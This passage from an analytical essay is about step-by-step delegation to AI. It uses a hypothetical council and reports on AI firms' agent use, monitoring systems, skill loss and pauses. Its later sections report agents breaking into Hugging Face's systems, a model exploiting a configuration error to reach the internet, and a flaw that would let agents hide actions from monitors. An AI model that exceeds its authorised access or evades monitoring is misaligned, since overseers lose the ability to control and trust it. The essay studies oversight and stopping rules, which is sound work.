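*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortage of attention outside engineering. By August 2026, employees' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Many have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising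 AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

The same report found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Whether that is a reason to let them continue without asking depends partly on whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, which the study never discusses, as Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. He also draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science from the early 1980s, whose central lesson is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. On this view, we should expect people to do more supervising, but they may not be able to do it well when they have time to read only part of what they supervise.

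### From under 1% to 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works without any person). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led in March at 1%, which suggests that nearly all of the rise happened between then and August.

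Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal messages and other records. A model that rates too high would inflate every month's figure, so the rise is probably more reliable than the level, provided that the model and the records stayed much the same. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, but not how important that work is.

Much of the supervision is automated as well. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to more than 20,000 blocks over the month. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Employees also watch the agents they direct, so people see more than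 these 50. But if the second system ranks the flagged transcripts badly, people are unlikely to discover this from the one in 2,000 that reaches them.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that people remain in control, that most of the speed-up comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, and that there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with much of the assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his summary of one finding, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

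Readers can't check how METR reached these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but because of the redactions the public has to rely on METR's judgement about whether people are still in control.

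Delegation is also growing at OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, and that the agents handle increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often.

These figures show a chain in that each stage of delegation began from the one before, but they do not show that anyone reviewed each stage before allowing the next. An organisation could produce the same figures if hundreds of employees each handed over a little more for convenience. The council would have had at most one review between March and August.

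### Whether anyone has lost the way back

*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. Some worried about losing their skills or their jobs. Anthropic also reports that some engineers collaborated less with colleagues as they worked more with AI, which could reduce what they learn from one another. But the study relied on engineers' own accounts and did not test whether they had become worse at programming.

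Hiring may matter more in the long run, because today's juniors become the experts who could take the work back from AI. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. The number of juniors may still have grown, because the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff tripled too, it would have twice as many juniors as before. The number of future experts would then be growing, but more slowly than the amount of AI-written work they might one day have to take over.

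Employers can also protect training deliberately. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for *Working with AI* (November 2026), which HeadTopics summarises in Japanese. At one law firm, junior lawyers were getting less practice at drafting because AI had begun to write the first drafts of some documents. The firm then had junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. This is one firm's account, and correcting a draft may not teach everything that writing one does. But it shows that an organisation can notice such a loss and respond without giving up the AI.

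The best-known measurement of experienced professionals is in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

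The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. If the cause was lost skill, the loss appeared within months. A council that expected its senior budget officers to keep their abilities for years would have reason to worry.

But other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may have differed too. The detection rate for examinations with AI was 25.3%, which is also lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Since the AI was meant to help them find more, this suggests that at least part of the fall came from something other than lost skill.

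Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study can't show that the fall was permanent. The doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, and they may have paid less attention on the days without it. A few weeks without any AI might have restored their old detection rate, but researchers could have found this out only if they had removed the AI altogether and kept measuring the rate.

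Companies could learn something similar about programmers from an outage. If Claude were unavailable for a day, Anthropic could compare how much work its engineers finished and how many mistakes they made with their own records from before 2025. One day would be too short to show whether they could relearn what they had forgotten, but repeated outages over several years would show whether each was harder to work through than the last.

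## Judging the whole series and being able to stop

Before step 1, the council could decide what it will check each year and which results would make it stop. A council needs a plan of this kind, even if the self-torturer can do without one. Waiting for an outage is a poor way to find out whether an organisation can still manage without its AI system.

### Five rules and where they would stop the council

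Step-by-step evaluation fails in several ways, so the council needs more than one rule to replace it. Some of these rules can draw on *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). The paper proposes a framework for how people and AI agents should pass tasks, authority and responsibility to one another. It reports no experiments and mostly concerns software agents delegating to other agents, so applying it to a council is an inference.

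| Rule | Failure it addresses | When the council stops | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each state with all earlier ones, by written starting standards | Standards that shift with use | Before step 6 | Inference from the arguments about plans and changing preferences |
| Cap the total authority delegated | Small grants that add up | Before step 7 | Tomašev and colleagues, for software permissions |
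| End the authority each year unless a majority renews it | Silence that counts as approval | Whenever no majority forms | Tomašev and colleagues propose permissions that lapse; the yearly vote is an inference |
| Write a budget without the system every year | Lost skill | Before step 8 | Tomašev and colleagues want people to keep some tasks; the pass mark is an inference |
| Ask people outside the chain to review it | Reviewers whom the chain has changed | Before step 6 or later, depending on the reviewers | Inference, though AI companies have begun something similar |

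The stopping points depend on invented figures. In the earlier table of service quality and self-government, the starting council scores the town at +2 after step 5, +1.8 after step 6 and +0.8 after step 8. A council that asked only whether the town was better off than before step 1 would approve the first eight steps, even though the score had been falling since step 6. It would refuse step 6 if it compared the result with the best earlier state, the one after step 5.

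The standards have to be in writing because, by the time the councillors vote on step 6, they give self-government only half the weight they originally did. The standards also have to be specific enough for a later council to apply. Every step would satisfy a standard like "We value local democracy", but some might fail one like "We would not fill potholes a week sooner if residents could no longer tell which councillor to blame".

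Suppose the cap lets the system decide at most a tenth of the £40 million budget without a majority voting for it. Steps 1 to 6 stay within the cap, because the council still votes on all the spending. At step 7 the whole draft can take effect without a majority, so the council has to refuse that step. The cap must apply to the total, because even with a limit of £10,000 on each transfer, 400 transfers would move £4 million. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want organisations to check the combined effect of many separate permissions. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for as long as the task takes and withdraw it at once if the system behaves suspiciously.

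A yearly expiry date reverses the outcome when the council is divided or members are absent. Suppose four of nine councillors support the system, two oppose it and three stay away. Under step 7, the draft takes effect because only two object. If the system's authority instead lapses unless five members renew it, it ends because only four vote in favour. But a council that has come to like every step will renew them all, so this rule alone would never stop the council in the table.

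Councillors also won't let the authority lapse if the town then can't produce a budget, so they need regular trials of working without the system. Suppose the officers must write a lawful budget within 12 weeks. They could do it in 8 weeks before step 1, and each step after step 4 adds 1.5 weeks. They would take 11 weeks after step 6 and 12.5 after step 7, so the council would not go on to step 8. A missed trial should count as a failed one, or officers will postpone it whenever there is an emergency.

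The trial also gives the officers practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately leaving people some tasks that an AI system would do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. Otherwise people step in only for rare and difficult cases, without the routine experience that would prepare them. For junior staff, they propose tasks just beyond what each person can do, with less AI help as the person improves.

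Outside reviewers are useful only if the chain has not changed them too. If a panel gives self-government a weight of $w$, it refuses step $k$ when

$$0.2k\,w > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k > \frac{5}{w}$$

A panel with a weight of 1 refuses step 6, and one with a weight of 0.8 refuses step 7. A panel with a weight of 0.5 or below never refuses. Councillors from a town that has lived at step 10 for years might therefore approve everything. The council could instead choose residents by lot and give them the original submissions, without the system's summaries.

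### Approval by habit

Tomašev and colleagues warn that if people receive too many requests to approve small parts of a task, they may start approving them by rule of thumb. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code may be an example. A council that renewed ten powers separately every year would run the same risk. With one yearly vote on the whole arrangement, the council would spend less time voting and would have to consider whether it wants the arrangement as a whole, which it never asked before.

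Tomašev and colleagues would let routine, low-stakes work proceed without interruption, but would require a written justification or manual work when uncertainty or the stakes are high. They also suggest a "pre-mortem", in which reviewers describe how a decision might fail before they approve it. They warn that a human reviewer without real control may be there only to take the blame.

They propose fixed points in a chain of agents passing work to one another. At each point, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person in charge for fresh authority. At step 8, for example, the council could require the supplier to cover the cost of mistaken transfers, or require the system to ask before each one.

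Their framework would give agents with good records more freedom and less oversight. This could make the council's problem worse, because it is how the council went from handing over parks and libraries to handing over the whole budget. They recognise that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. But even an honest record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will do on harder ones, so a policy of rewarding success with more authority needs a limit that success can't raise.

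For whole societies, someone would have to measure how much influence people have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three proposals from Kulveit and colleagues, which are to estimate human disempowerment, prevent excessive AI influence and strengthen human influence. Since they expect losses in the economy, culture and the state, the estimates would have to cover all three. One possible economic measure is the share of output that goes to workers. Like the council's counts of amendments and complaints, it is most useful if the record starts early.

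### What happened when AI companies stopped

AI companies have recently made, changed and acted on commitments to stop. Most of these commitments are about developing AI models rather than handing decisions to AI, so they are only an analogy for the council's situation. But they show how organisations behave when stopping could put them behind their rivals.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

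The new commitment is easier to keep, but it protects people least when the race is closest. If a company is two months ahead and needs five months to fix a dangerous flaw, its lead covers only two of those months. If two companies with this policy are level, neither has to stop at all. Yet if each could trust the other to stop too, both could stop for five months without either falling behind the other.

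*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test in July. The company first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided separately whether each type of work could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its research.

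OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the breach is real. At step 7 of the council's chain, by contrast, the draft goes through when there is doubt.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and using them with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*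 (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they reported in October. OpenAI, not the evaluators, decided when to continue.

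OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a broader industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

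In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some training too. At the end of November it went further, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular risk. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so it was willing to accept a delay despite pressure from investors as well as rivals.

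Holding back a release does not stop a company from handing more of its own work to the model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risks. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, which is more relevant here because it delays delegation inside the company. Exame also describes staff at both companies debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt.

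So companies in a close race can stop for days or weeks. It is much less clear whether they can reverse a step for years. OpenAI took back one power, internet access, and resumed training without it. But it continued its main programme, and Anthropic postponed its next model without abandoning it. Both companies were also slowing down in the same few months, so each had less to lose. At step 8, the council might have to give up an ability that its neighbours kept, and none of these cases shows whether it could.

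Most of the stops also followed security incidents, which are sudden and easy to recognise. It is harder to notice that an officer is gradually forgetting how to write a budget. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic, which he runs, would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know this. That is a fair objection to any promise that depends entirely on the judgement of people inside the chain.

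Amodei's answer relies partly on outsiders. He supports embedded evaluators with much the same access as employees, and laws to limit the pace of development across the industry. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, although thezvi argues that their access falls short of the original promise. A law could also solve the problem of the two evenly matched companies, because each could stop without trusting the other. Anthropic plans its own framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). To work as a stopping rule, the framework will have to name results that would require the company to stop.

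### Arbitrary limits, good reforms and bad starting points

The council needs some limit, even though nobody can show that its cap should be £4 million and not £4.1 million. Many nearby figures would serve equally well, just as no particular grain turns sand into a heap. Although nothing special happens in the thirty-first minute, OpenAI's 30-minute rule is still useful.

A later council could exploit this arbitrariness by raising the cap gradually. At 5% a year, the cap would exceed the whole £40 million budget after 48 increases. The council should therefore compare any proposed cap with the original one, and require a larger majority to raise it than to keep it. A requirement that a majority vote yes is harder to weaken gradually, which is a reason to prefer it to a monetary cap.

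A more troubling objection is that judging the whole series favours the standards people held at the start. Britain extended the vote in stages between 1832 and 1928. Many of the men who passed the first reform would have opposed votes for all adults, so the series would have failed by their standards. It might have passed if each extension had been judged only against the one before.

This defeats any rule that gives the starting standards a permanent veto. It has less force against a rule that halts the chain until a majority votes openly for the whole of it. If the final council is right to give self-government no weight, a one-year halt after step 5 delays each of the five remaining gains by a year, for a total loss of 5 units. If the starting council was right, completing the chain leaves the town 3 units worse off every year than it was at step 5. If a unit of service quality is worth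 the same in both cases, a needless one-year halt loses less than wrongly completing the chain does over two years, which is 6 units.

Each extension of the vote also gave more people a say in whether to keep it, whereas the council's later steps leave people less able to object or go back. Reviewers can reasonably be more lenient with changes that give more people the power to reverse them. Step-by-step evaluation can also favour the status quo, which by step 10 is the AI system.

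The starting standards may also have been bad. A council that had always neglected its poorest ward might write that neglect into its standards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats the ability to set new goals as part of being in control, so a council that could never revise its first standards would have lost some control to its predecessors.

The council can revise the standards if it keeps the old version and scores the chain by both versions. After step 8, the town scores +0.8 at the starting weight and about +6.6 at the weight the council then holds, a difference due entirely to the council's change of mind.

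Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers a partial model for such records. It keeps the company's former safety goals with their original wording and dates, including one from February 2026 that Anthropic marked as completed in October, so outsiders can check the company against what it first promised. A council's archive would also need the reasons for each change. "Residents from the poorest ward showed us what we had missed" is a reason to judge the chain by the new standards, but "nobody asks about this any more" may only describe how the chain has changed the town.
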